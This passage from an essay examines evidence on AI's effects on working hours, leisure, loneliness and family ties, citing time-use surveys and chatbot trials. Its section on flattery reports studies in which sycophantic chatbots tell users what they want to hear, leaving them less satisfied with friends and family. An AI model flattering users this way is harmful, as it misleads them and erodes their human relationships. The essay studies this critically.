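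A defender of the claim can reply that these are changes in living arrangements, and that love and attachment lasted through all of them. Stevenson gives this reply some support. She argues that relationships, caregiving and community have always been important to wellbeing, whatever people's economic roles. Women whom law and custom kept out of most paid work still found purpose and dignity among their children, neighbours and congregations. (Whether people today could live well without paid work is a larger question, on which she also has evidence about income and meaning.)

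The job studies also partly fit the reply. An unmarried couple may be as devoted as a married one, and moving out doesn't make a father stop loving his daughter. People also seem to have given up marriage more readily than children. An average import shock raised the share of young women who had never married by 1.2 percentage points but lowered the share with children at home by only 0.7, and robots left the total number of births unchanged.

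But these economists counted weddings, births and households, and none of them measured love. People can grow apart without any change in those numbers, and the numbers can fall even when people stay close. Stevenson herself describes men who lost their work and then withdrew as partners and parents. Such a man may love his children as much as before, but they would hardly say that family life had stayed the same.

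The reply also relies on a feature of older machines that AI does not share. Looms, washing machines and factory robots took over paid and unpaid work that families had done, but left people to provide most of the affection and conversation. The past is therefore decent evidence that attachment can survive when family members stop needing each other's labour, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can also comfort a child after a nightmare or ask a husband how his day went.

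## Is AI giving people more free time, and where does it go?

If machines take over more work, families might get more time together. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. People could then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Keynes thought most people would want even that much work only because they would be unhappy with none.

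Keynes correctly predicted the growth in wealth, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that by 2011 output per head in the United Kingdom was already about five times its 1931 level. Over the same period, men's average working year fell from 2,500 hours to 1,840, or about 35 hours a week, while Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week implies 780 hours a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that employed Americans worked an average of 5.02 hours a day in 2025, weekends included, which also comes to about 35 hours a week.

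British men gained most of their extra free time in retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Crafts estimates that his expected lifetime waking hours outside paid work rose by 58%, and that 69% of the gain came in retirement. Using what experts of the 1930s believed about life expectancy, Crafts calculates that Keynes would probably have predicted a lifetime rise of 53%, so by this measure Keynes was slightly too cautious. But about three-quarters of the extra retirement came from men living longer, and only a quarter from their stopping work earlier.

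Men also used some of the gain to do more housework as married women took paid jobs. Leisure alone rose by about 42%, though that figure relies on Crafts's guess at how much housework men did in 1931. In *The Figure*, the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse estimates that a 20-year-old student today will work an average of roughly 20 hours a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930. Its calculation also counts the additional years of education.

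The timing of free time matters for family life. A man with eleven more years of retirement can spend them with his grandchildren. But during his working years, his time outside paid work grew by only 21%, and more than half of that increase was holiday, so he gained much less time on ordinary evenings when his own children were small.

### Why higher output may not shorten the week

When people produce and earn more per hour, two effects push their working hours in opposite directions. Richer people want more of most things, including free time, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off also costs them more in lost pay, which gives them a reason to keep working. This is called the substitution effect.

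Suppose a woman has 112 waking hours a week and works 40 of them at $20 an hour, earning $800. An AI system then doubles her hourly output, and her employer doubles her pay to $40 an hour. She could earn the same $800 in 20 hours, or keep working 40 hours and earn $1,600.

The income effect is how her hours would change if her pay stayed at $20 an hour but somebody gave her $800 a week, raising her income to $1,600 for 40 hours' work. In a simple textbook model, she spends a fixed share of her maximum possible income on free time. Before the gift, that maximum is $2,240, which she would earn by working all 112 available hours. She keeps 72 of those hours free, giving up $1,440 in pay, or 64% of the maximum. The gift raises the maximum to $3,040, and 64% of that pays for nearly 98 free hours at $20 each. The income effect alone therefore cuts her working week to about 14 hours, close to Keynes's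 fifteen.

If she gets the rise instead of the gift, the most she could earn is $4,480, but each free hour costs her $40 in lost pay. Spending 64% of the total on free time therefore buys 72 hours, the same as at the start, so she works 40 hours again and has twice the money. In this model the substitution effect exactly cancels the income effect.

British men cut their hours by about a quarter as the country became five times richer, so for them the income effect was somewhat stronger. Keynes implicitly assumed it would be far stronger. He saw that it might not be, because he thought people could satisfy their needs for food and comfort but perhaps never their desire to be superior to others. Other economists blame new products and advertising for making people want more. Crafts adds that people have to pay for a long retirement, which makes it hard to drop to fifteen hours a week in their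 forties.

The woman in the example also needs her employer to pass the gain on to her. If the firm keeps it, or customers get it through lower prices, she has no extra income that would let her work less. If superintelligence made her work worthless, she would lose no pay by taking an hour off, and she would be closer to the case with the gift, provided somebody gave her one. Studies of lottery winners and cash payments are a better guide to that case than the history of wages.

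### Work now, leisure later

Cowen expects AI to strengthen the substitution effect first. In his July 2026 talk, he argued that someone who learns to use AI now will earn more for years afterwards, so taking time off early in a career now means giving up a lot of income. An 18-year-old who waits until 23 starts years behind their peers. He applies this to most jobs, including horse and dog training, and says AI has made him much busier too.

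Cowen expects what he calls the "leisure dividend" to come late in life. People would work intensely for years and then have a long stretch of freedom, perhaps with grandchildren or great-grandchildren, whereas economists usually assume that people prefer to spread work and leisure evenly. He points out that retirement has already shifted leisure towards the end of life, and the British figures support this.

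His evidence that AI is making people work harder is thinner. It consists largely of his own calendar and the pressures he sees around him, and he was speaking to staff at an AI company. Part of the reward he describes comes from being ahead of other people, so if every dog trainer gives up their evenings to learn AI early, none of them gets ahead. The pressure to learn early could also end sooner than he thinks if AI becomes so easy to use that a late starter loses very little.

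If he is right, parents of young children would wait longest for more free time. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), people aged 35 to 44 had the least leisure of any age group in 2025, at 3.9 hours a day, while those aged 75 and over had the most, at 7.4.

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence that AI is associated with longer working hours. They used time diaries collected between 2004 and 2023 from 124,385 Americans aged 16 to 65, excluding people who worked in the technology sector. To measure each occupation's exposure to AI, they had an OpenAI model compare descriptions of its tasks with the texts of influential AI patents. Management analysts were among the most exposed, and dancers, barbers and meat packers were among the least.

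After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people in more exposed occupations began to work longer. Weekly hours rose by 3.75 more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. Over the full two decades, the same difference in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours of work, and with about half that when Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time. People in exposed occupations mainly gave up leisure away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling.

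Jiang and colleagues find signs of a substitution effect, because both wages and hours were higher in exposed occupations. They also find that employers played a part. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs where AI could direct and evaluate remote workers. The increase in hours was also largest where a few employers dominated local hiring, or where firms competed so hard that customers got most of the benefit. Many workers in those markets would produce more without getting a raise.

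ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain the 3.75 extra hours. They amount to more than a tenth of the average working week in the diaries, which end only about a year after its release. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a Pew survey from July 2023 in which just 12% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work. Even if the share of workers using it were 33 percentage points higher in the exposed occupations, each user would have had to work about eleven extra hours a week to produce the gap. Some people may have worked longer because their employers expected more of them, whether or not they used AI. But something else probably also lengthened hours in these occupations, perhaps changes in office work after the pandemic. The diary study is better evidence that AI had not shortened the working week by 2023 than that it had lengthened it by half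 a day.

### What households did with ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's 2026 figures, which Blank and colleagues cite, 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work. The figure excludes the versions that companies buy for their staff. Not all of these messages were for fun, since people also ask chatbots about homework, tax forms and rashes.

Blank and colleagues studied what people do with any time they save, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households had agreed to let Comscore, a media measurement company, record the sites they visited. An OpenAI model classified 160,000 sites as productive (such as job boards and course pages), leisure or mixed.

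Comparing ChatGPT users with other people would be misleading. Somebody who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time online, without either causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore looked at each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites ChatGPT could partly replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, were more likely to start using it later. The economists estimated ChatGPT's effect using only the part of adoption that this earlier browsing predicted, and compared households of similar age and income in the same area.

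Blank and colleagues estimate that, between 2022 and 2024, adopting ChatGPT increased time on leisure sites by a factor of about four and a half and left time on productive sites unchanged, even counting ChatGPT itself. Leisure's share of browsing rose by about 31 percentage points. Gaming sites gained share, search and news sites lost some, and social media hardly changed. Yet people seemed to use ChatGPT mostly for chores and study, because they spent 80% of their browsing time in the half-hour around each use on productive sites. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT makes such tasks 76% to 176% more efficient and that people spend the time they save on leisure.

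If they are right, AI has had opposite effects at home and at work, and there is a plausible reason for that. A father who can fill in a school form in half the time will not look for a second form, but an employer can usually find more work for somebody who finishes early. (Families did once find more laundry to do when they got washing machines, so even at home this isn't guaranteed.)

The size of the effect is doubtful, though. The margin of error runs from about 11% more leisure browsing to about eighteen times as much. A household counted as an adopter if anyone had opened ChatGPT on its computer at least once, and by late 2024 adopters spent only about 2.5% of their browsing time on it. Such light use seems unlikely to have multiplied leisure browsing by four and a half. Many of the sites that predicted adoption were for students, and someone who was a student in 2021 might be playing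 more games by 2024 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. On the other hand, the more exposed households had not been changing differently from the others in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the economists controlled for the broad types of site each household visited.

Saved time also does not explain where the adopters' extra hours on the computer came from. They spent as long as before on productive sites, so ChatGPT had not freed any of their browsing hours, but their total time on the computer rose about three and a half times. They might have moved from a phone to a laptop, watched less television, slept less or talked less over dinner. The records cover neither phones nor life away from the screen, so they cannot distinguish a family that lost an hour of conversation from one that switched devices.

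### People, hobbies or screens?

In 2025, interviewers for the American Time Use Survey asked about 6,100 people aged 15 and over how they had spent the whole of the previous day. On average, they had 5 hours and 10 minutes of leisure and spent half of it watching television, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. They spent 37 minutes on games and leisure computer use, 35 minutes socialising in person, and about 20 minutes on sport and exercise. They read for another 16 minutes, according to the Bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026).

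Over the past decade, the gap between the time Americans spend socialising and the time they spend on games and computers has narrowed. In 2015, they spent 41 minutes a day socialising and 25 minutes on games and computers. The share who socialised on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Those who did socialise spent nearly two hours doing so in 2025, slightly longer than in 2015, so the decline in average socialising time comes entirely from fewer people socialising on a given day.

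AI has not brought an obvious increase in leisure time. People aged 35 to 44 had 3.8 hours a day in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025), and 3.9 in 2025. For people aged 75 and over, it fell from 7.6 hours to 7.4. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the 2025 survey also missed six weeks because of a government shutdown. Television still dominates leisure time. Video took more than half of it for the fourth year in a row, according to a trade body's analysis reported in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026).

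These categories include some family time. The survey records only the main activity, so a mother who watches a film with her daughter counts as watching television. Board games are grouped with video games and social media. Among adults living with a child under six, those without jobs spent 3.3 hours a day caring for and helping the children of the household, compared with 1.7 hours for those with jobs. But many of those without jobs will have given up work to look after children, so we can't assume that an office worker whose working day AI shortens would spend the extra time that way.

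Screens may also attract people for a reason unrelated to saved time. In 2021, the economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst studied why young American men were working less. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, these men's working hours had fallen more than any other group's over about fifteen years, and they had shifted their leisure towards video games and other recreational computer use.

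Aguiar and his co-authors explained this with the idea of a leisure luxury, an activity that takes more than its share of any extra free time. Blank and colleagues found that leisure browsing is one by studying how people browse when rain keeps them indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 10%, leisure browsing rose by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%. A quicker way to do a chore such as paying bills leaves people with time to spare, because they have only so many bills. But when a leisure luxury such as a game improves, people want to spend longer on it, and some of the extra hours can come out of paid work.

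Young men may therefore have worked less partly because games improved. Or they may have lost work first and filled the time with games. To separate these explanations, Aguiar and his colleagues compared computer leisure with eating, sleeping and personal care, which they assumed technology had not improved. Extra free time alone should have increased each activity by its usual proportion, so any further growth in gaming suggests that games had become more attractive.

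AI could do the same by making games, videos and AI companions more absorbing, even if it saved no one any time. That would also weaken the case that chatbots have made chores much faster. Blank and colleagues test what happens if ChatGPT improves leisure as well as chores. Under their least favourable assumptions, the efficiency gain falls from 176% to less than 2%.

### Separating AI from older trends

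Young men's move towards gaming began in the 2000s, and most of the decade from 2015 to 2025 had passed before anyone could use ChatGPT. The pandemic also fell in the middle of that decade. People are interviewed only once for the time-use survey, so researchers can't use it to follow a family as it takes up AI. The survey would probably record an evening spent chatting with a bot as computer use.

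A better study would follow the same people from before they started using AI, collecting diaries of what they did and who was with them, and records of their AI use on phones as well as computers. The survey's interviewers already ask, for most activities, who else was in the room. If they also asked about AI use, researchers could check whether socialising had fallen faster among users than among similar non-users.

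An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly choose which households get a capable AI agent for a year and compare their evenings with those of other households, since older trends would affect both groups equally. To study working hours, they would need to randomise whole workplaces, because a single worker who finishes early may just be given more work. Zhao and colleagues ran a small experiment in the other direction, taking AI away from ChatGPT users, who then spent more time socialising. But their longest break from AI was two weeks, and few people change their working hours or decide when to retire in that time.

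## Are chatbots taking the place of friends, partners and parents?

Altman expects people to keep wanting each other's company because they care about other people and hardly at all about machines. But he has also told a podcast host that young people especially use ChatGPT, his own company's chatbot, "as a therapist, a life coach" (quoted in Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). Both remarks could be true, since people can take a chatbot's advice without caring about it. It therefore matters whether people ask a chatbot for advice, treat it as a friend or have a romance with it, but many surveys don't separate these uses.

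### Advice, friendship and romance

Advice is the most common of the three. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, polled 2,000 British adults for *The Imitation Game*, a briefing it published in October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of Generation Z adults. Of all respondents who did this, 54% found AI more helpful than their friends and family, and 30% found it equally helpful.

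That 54% is about 11% of all adults. They are also self-selected, because people whose friends give good advice have less reason to ask a chatbot. Some may have meant only that the chatbot replied at midnight or knew the rules on child custody.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In July 2026 the same polling company, Opinium, found that about 42% of British adults had turned to AI for some kind of advice (Uswitch, *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice*, 2026). Research by thortful found that one in six Britons had chosen a chatbot's advice over a friend's (Ingham, *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend*, 2026), though thortful sells greetings cards and so has some commercial interest in friendship.

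In August 2026, the Korean recruitment service Catch asked 1,110 Generation Z job seekers whom they turned to first with a worry. The news site iNews24 reports that 31% chose friends, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% a romantic partner. Job seekers may worry mostly about applications and interviews, which chatbots handle well, so the ranking might differ for grief or a failing marriage.

Fewer people regard a chatbot as a friend. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant social or emotional exchanges with AI, and a third of those, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered it a friend. The counselling body NCPS reports that in a 2025 Ipsos poll in Britain, 18% had asked AI about personal problems and 11% had treated it as someone to talk to.

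Most of this use is occasional. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of a representative British sample had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The survey counts people and the analysis counts messages, so someone who asks forty questions about spreadsheets and one about her marriage would count in the survey as a person who confides in AI but would hardly affect the share of messages.

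Figures for teenagers vary even more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of American teenagers turned to chatbots for personal support. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Teenagers can try a companion app for role-play or out of curiosity without confiding in it. *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Slashdot, 2026) reports on an international Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, in which 33% said they had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Since only about 7% lacked such a friendship, at least three-quarters of those with an AI companion must have had one.

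Romance with chatbots seems to be rare, though the evidence is poor. Zhang and colleagues studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, including romantic partners. Even there, only 3.6% of the 331 people still using chatbots after a year described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. The Russian trade site Sostav reported in July 2026 that one in ten Americans flirts with chatbots, but people may flirt as a joke. In an Ipsos survey, 7% of Britons said they had asked AI for romantic advice, but this was presumably about relationships with people.

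### Why surveys of heavy users can't settle it

Researchers use "displacement" to mean giving AI time or trust that would otherwise have gone to another person. AI supplements human contact when it adds to it instead. A widower who talks to a chatbot at two in the morning, when everyone he knows is asleep, is supplementing his human contact. It becomes displacement if he then stops ringing his brother on Sundays.

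If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier and see their friends less, chatbots may be displacing friends. It's also possible that the loneliness came before the heavy use, or that something else, such as a divorce, caused both. The same alternatives apply to the survey that linked daily AI use to depression.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, though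 Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution about it.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This pattern would fit chatbots displacing time with people, but because the comparison uses chatbot use and in-person contact from the same survey, it can't distinguish users who had gradually lost touch with friends from those who had never seen much of other people.

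Some users may also be more vulnerable. Earlier research from the same Stanford laboratory found lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). However, these are the people most likely to have been unhappy already.

### What the experiments found

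Short experiments suggest that chatbots can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared talking to an AI companion with talking to another person and with other activities, such as watching YouTube. The companion relieved loneliness about as well as the human conversation did, and better than YouTube. In a separate study in the same paper, people who used a companion over a week felt less lonely after using it. People also underestimated how much it would help.

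OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then ran a four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to type, to speak with a neutral-voiced ChatGPT or to speak with a more expressive one. They also assigned them to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one, making nine combinations.

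On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change. As Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season could have caused both.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those who spoke to it ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. They were also less emotionally dependent on it, meaning they felt less need for it and less distress without it. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. All these differences were tiny compared with how much people already differed at the start. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, while no type of voice or conversation had a coefficient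 above 0.04.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people become more attached to a warmer chatbot. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity, to make one model behave more or less as if it sought a relationship with its user. More than 2,000 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warmer versions clearly more engaging, but about 60% of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth conversation. People with warmer versions were still sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek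 AI companionship in future. They were no less lonely, and their general wellbeing was no better.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. The goodbyes suggest that many participants still cared somewhat about the model, although Altman might reply that the warmth wore off, as he would expect.

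Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive bot called Sam or write a one-sentence diary entry, every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam eased bad moods but reduced loneliness no more than the diary. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects people need to give support as well as receive it.

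*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people over 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

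The largest trial produced the worst result for chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked about half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

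Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more among people who stopped for two weeks than among those who stopped for a day. An effect of that size would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The fall was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly. A quarter of those who gave up AI for a day dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

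### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask what each chatbot was up against.

| Trial | Length | Alternative | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Single sessions | Another person, or YouTube | Fell as much as with a person, more than with YouTube |
| UBC | 2 weeks | A fellow student, or a diary | Same as with the diary, worse than with the student |
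| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Very small differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Life without AI | Higher than without AI |

A chatbot may well do someone more good than an evening of videos but less than a conversation with a classmate. Only the two trials with worrying results compared AI use with ordinary life, which for most people includes friends and family. Both also found that participants' time with other people changed, so together they are the best evidence so far that chatbots are taking the place of human company.

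The period a study covers also matters. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt just after a chat, whereas the longer trials measured how lonely they were in general. A man who feels better after twenty minutes with a chatbot may not bother to ring anyone. If he does this most evenings, he could be lonelier by the end of the month, even though each chat cheered him up.

The French result has another possible explanation. Fréget and colleagues asked people to talk about personal matters every day, which may do some harm whoever is listening. In the MIT trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health among people who discussed their feelings with AI than among those who discussed politics. Fréget suggests that AI conversations may prolong brooding. If the French study had included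 a third group who wrote a personal diary every day, it would have helped separate the effect of using AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters.

Most of these volunteers had not sought out an AI companion, and in the MIT trial 72% had never used one. People with many friends have more human contact to lose than people with none. Zhao and colleagues, however, accepted only users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

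Chatbots have also improved since these studies. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used an open model that was much weaker than the best systems at the time. A better chatbot might relieve loneliness for longer, or make people even less inclined to contact others.

### Flattery and the effort of human company

Ibrahim and colleagues tested one way a chatbot could make friends seem less appealing. In the first of their five studies, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from those close to them than from AI. In the second, a sycophantic chatbot, one that readily agrees with its user, gave more of both than a neutral one. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel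 they had already talked about it enough.

The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. By the end, users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by close friends and family, and were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it. They rated their satisfaction with their human contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version.

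Over three weeks, flattery changed whom people trusted and reduced how much they enjoyed other people's company, but they spent no less time with others. The drop in satisfaction is small, and it comes from a comparison with another chatbot, so it shows the effect of flattery, not of AI in general. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should matter most. On the other hand, their chatbot forgot everything between conversations. Friends might find it harder to compete with one that remembered a user's sister, job and recent quarrels.

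People may well choose the flattering version. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% preferred the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In an essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Heart & Soul*, the astrophysicist Marina Cortês explains the temptation by comparing AI with friends and family, who can be moody, irritable or short of time. A friend has to give up part of her evening to listen to a long story, which makes her harder to ask but may also make her attention worth more.

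### Couples, children and older relatives

Partners may be a little harder to replace than friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering conversation with a chatbot put people off confiding in a friend or relative more than it put them off confiding in a romantic partner. Couples can also use AI to help them talk to each other, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation. Theo Bertram, director of the Social Market Foundation, says this use is growing.

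People usually tell a chatbot only one side of a quarrel. Among the British adults in Uswitch's poll who had asked AI for advice, 23% said wrong advice had caused them a real problem, and 21% of those said the problem was a damaged relationship. That is about 2% of all adults, or some 40 people in the sample, and the damaged relationships could have been with friends or colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict made people more likely to blame the other person or worse at seeing that person's point of view. But the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred than the neutral one's, and people living with a partner can ask for such advice every week for years. Researchers did not question both partners in any of these trials, so the results can't show whether a husband noticed that his wife had stopped bringing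 her worries to him.

For parents, the best-supported effect is that chatbots replace some requests for help from their own relatives. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away, some participants asked family members for recipes and other help that they would normally have got from ChatGPT. A new mother might ask a chatbot about a rash, get an answer in seconds, and not call her own mother. The chatbot's answer may be better informed, but on the phone the two would probably also have talked about how everyone was sleeping and when the grandparents might visit.

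The trials described here are a weak guide to how AI toys and AI-read bedtime stories affect young children. Adults have already learned to wait their turn, put up with a bad mood and notice when someone else is upset, but a four-year-old is still learning these things, largely from people who get tired and sometimes say no. The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh argues in his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that kindness and politeness grew out of family ties, where obligations were strong and memories long. If that is right, a child could learn less from a toy that requires nothing in return than from an irritable brother. But a toy that talks to a child while her father cooks may be replacing a cartoon rather than him. A useful experiment would measure how much parents and children talk to each other in homes with and without the toy, and run long enough for the novelty to wear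 off.

The case for chatbots as a supplement to human company is stronger for older people, because many of them spend long hours with nobody to talk to. Nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot in a New York pilot programme that reported a fall in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. Without a similar group who had no chatbot, we can't tell how much of the fall it caused. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told *Fortune* that such a chatbot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, also thinks AI companions might help isolated elderly people more than they helped students.

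In elder care, a chatbot could take the place of family without the older person choosing it. A daughter who knows that her father has something to talk to may feel less guilty about missing a Sunday visit. If the chatbot made up for the missed visit, researchers who asked only the father about his loneliness would record no harm. They would also need to count the visits and ask the daughter. Elderly parents also need much from their families besides conversation, such as a lift to the hospital or help in the bath.

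### Gaps that people left

Many people who turn to chatbots may have had nobody suitable to turn to. In Elon's survey, half of those who used AI for personal, emotional or social questions said it made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, and one respondent said it got them through lonely moments, iNews24 reports. Aneesh thinks that family ties in rich societies had weakened long before chatbots arrived, and that this is one reason people take up AI. Americans were already spending less time with friends before ChatGPT, which fits this account.

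The gap-filling account doesn't fit everyone. Most of the young people in Gallup's survey who had an AI companion also had a close friend. The participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial who turned to other people after losing ChatGPT had got out of the habit of asking them, more than they had lacked people to ask. For users like these, the trial evidence favours displacement, though the effects are small and no randomised trial has followed such users for longer than about a month. The gap-filling account remains plausible for people who really are isolated, but it is mostly untested because few of the trials set out to recruit them.

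These experiments partly support Altman's premise. Few of them measured whether people prefer people to machines, but two give some sign that they do. After three weeks with a flattering chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were still slightly more inclined to take a problem to friends and family. And the Canadian students who had texted a stranger were more likely to keep it up after the trial than those who had talked to Sam. But people who prefer a friend may still use a machine if it is easier to reach. Writing about the Canadian trial in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection, argues that humans make better companions than bots, but only if somebody asks them to show up. The students had someone to text because researchers had found them a partner and told both of them to write every day.

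## What is AI doing to people who make art?

Altman expects creativity to last, as he expects family to. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he also predicts that many more people will be able to make art and that the world will want much more of it. He thinks experts "will probably still be much better than novices" if they adopt the new tools. He doesn't say whether those experts will still make a living from art.

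AI's effect on people who make art depends partly on who pays them. Novelists and bands sell to audiences. Other artists sell to firms, translating brochures, drawing icons or writing music for shops. Amateurs draw, sing or write for pleasure and earn little or nothing. Many people belong to more than one group, so a loss in one can affect another.

### Artists who sell to firms

A firm that needs an icon or a translation often cares little who made it, so AI should affect artists who do this kind of work first. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a website where firms hire people for short jobs, from January 2022 to April 2023. After the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, freelancers in design and art got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative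 to freelancers in less affected work. The less affected work included data entry and administrative services, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. ChatGPT's release had almost the same effect on writers and editors.

The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10 a month. But Hui and his co-authors had data only on people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so their results leave out any illustrator who had already closed her account.

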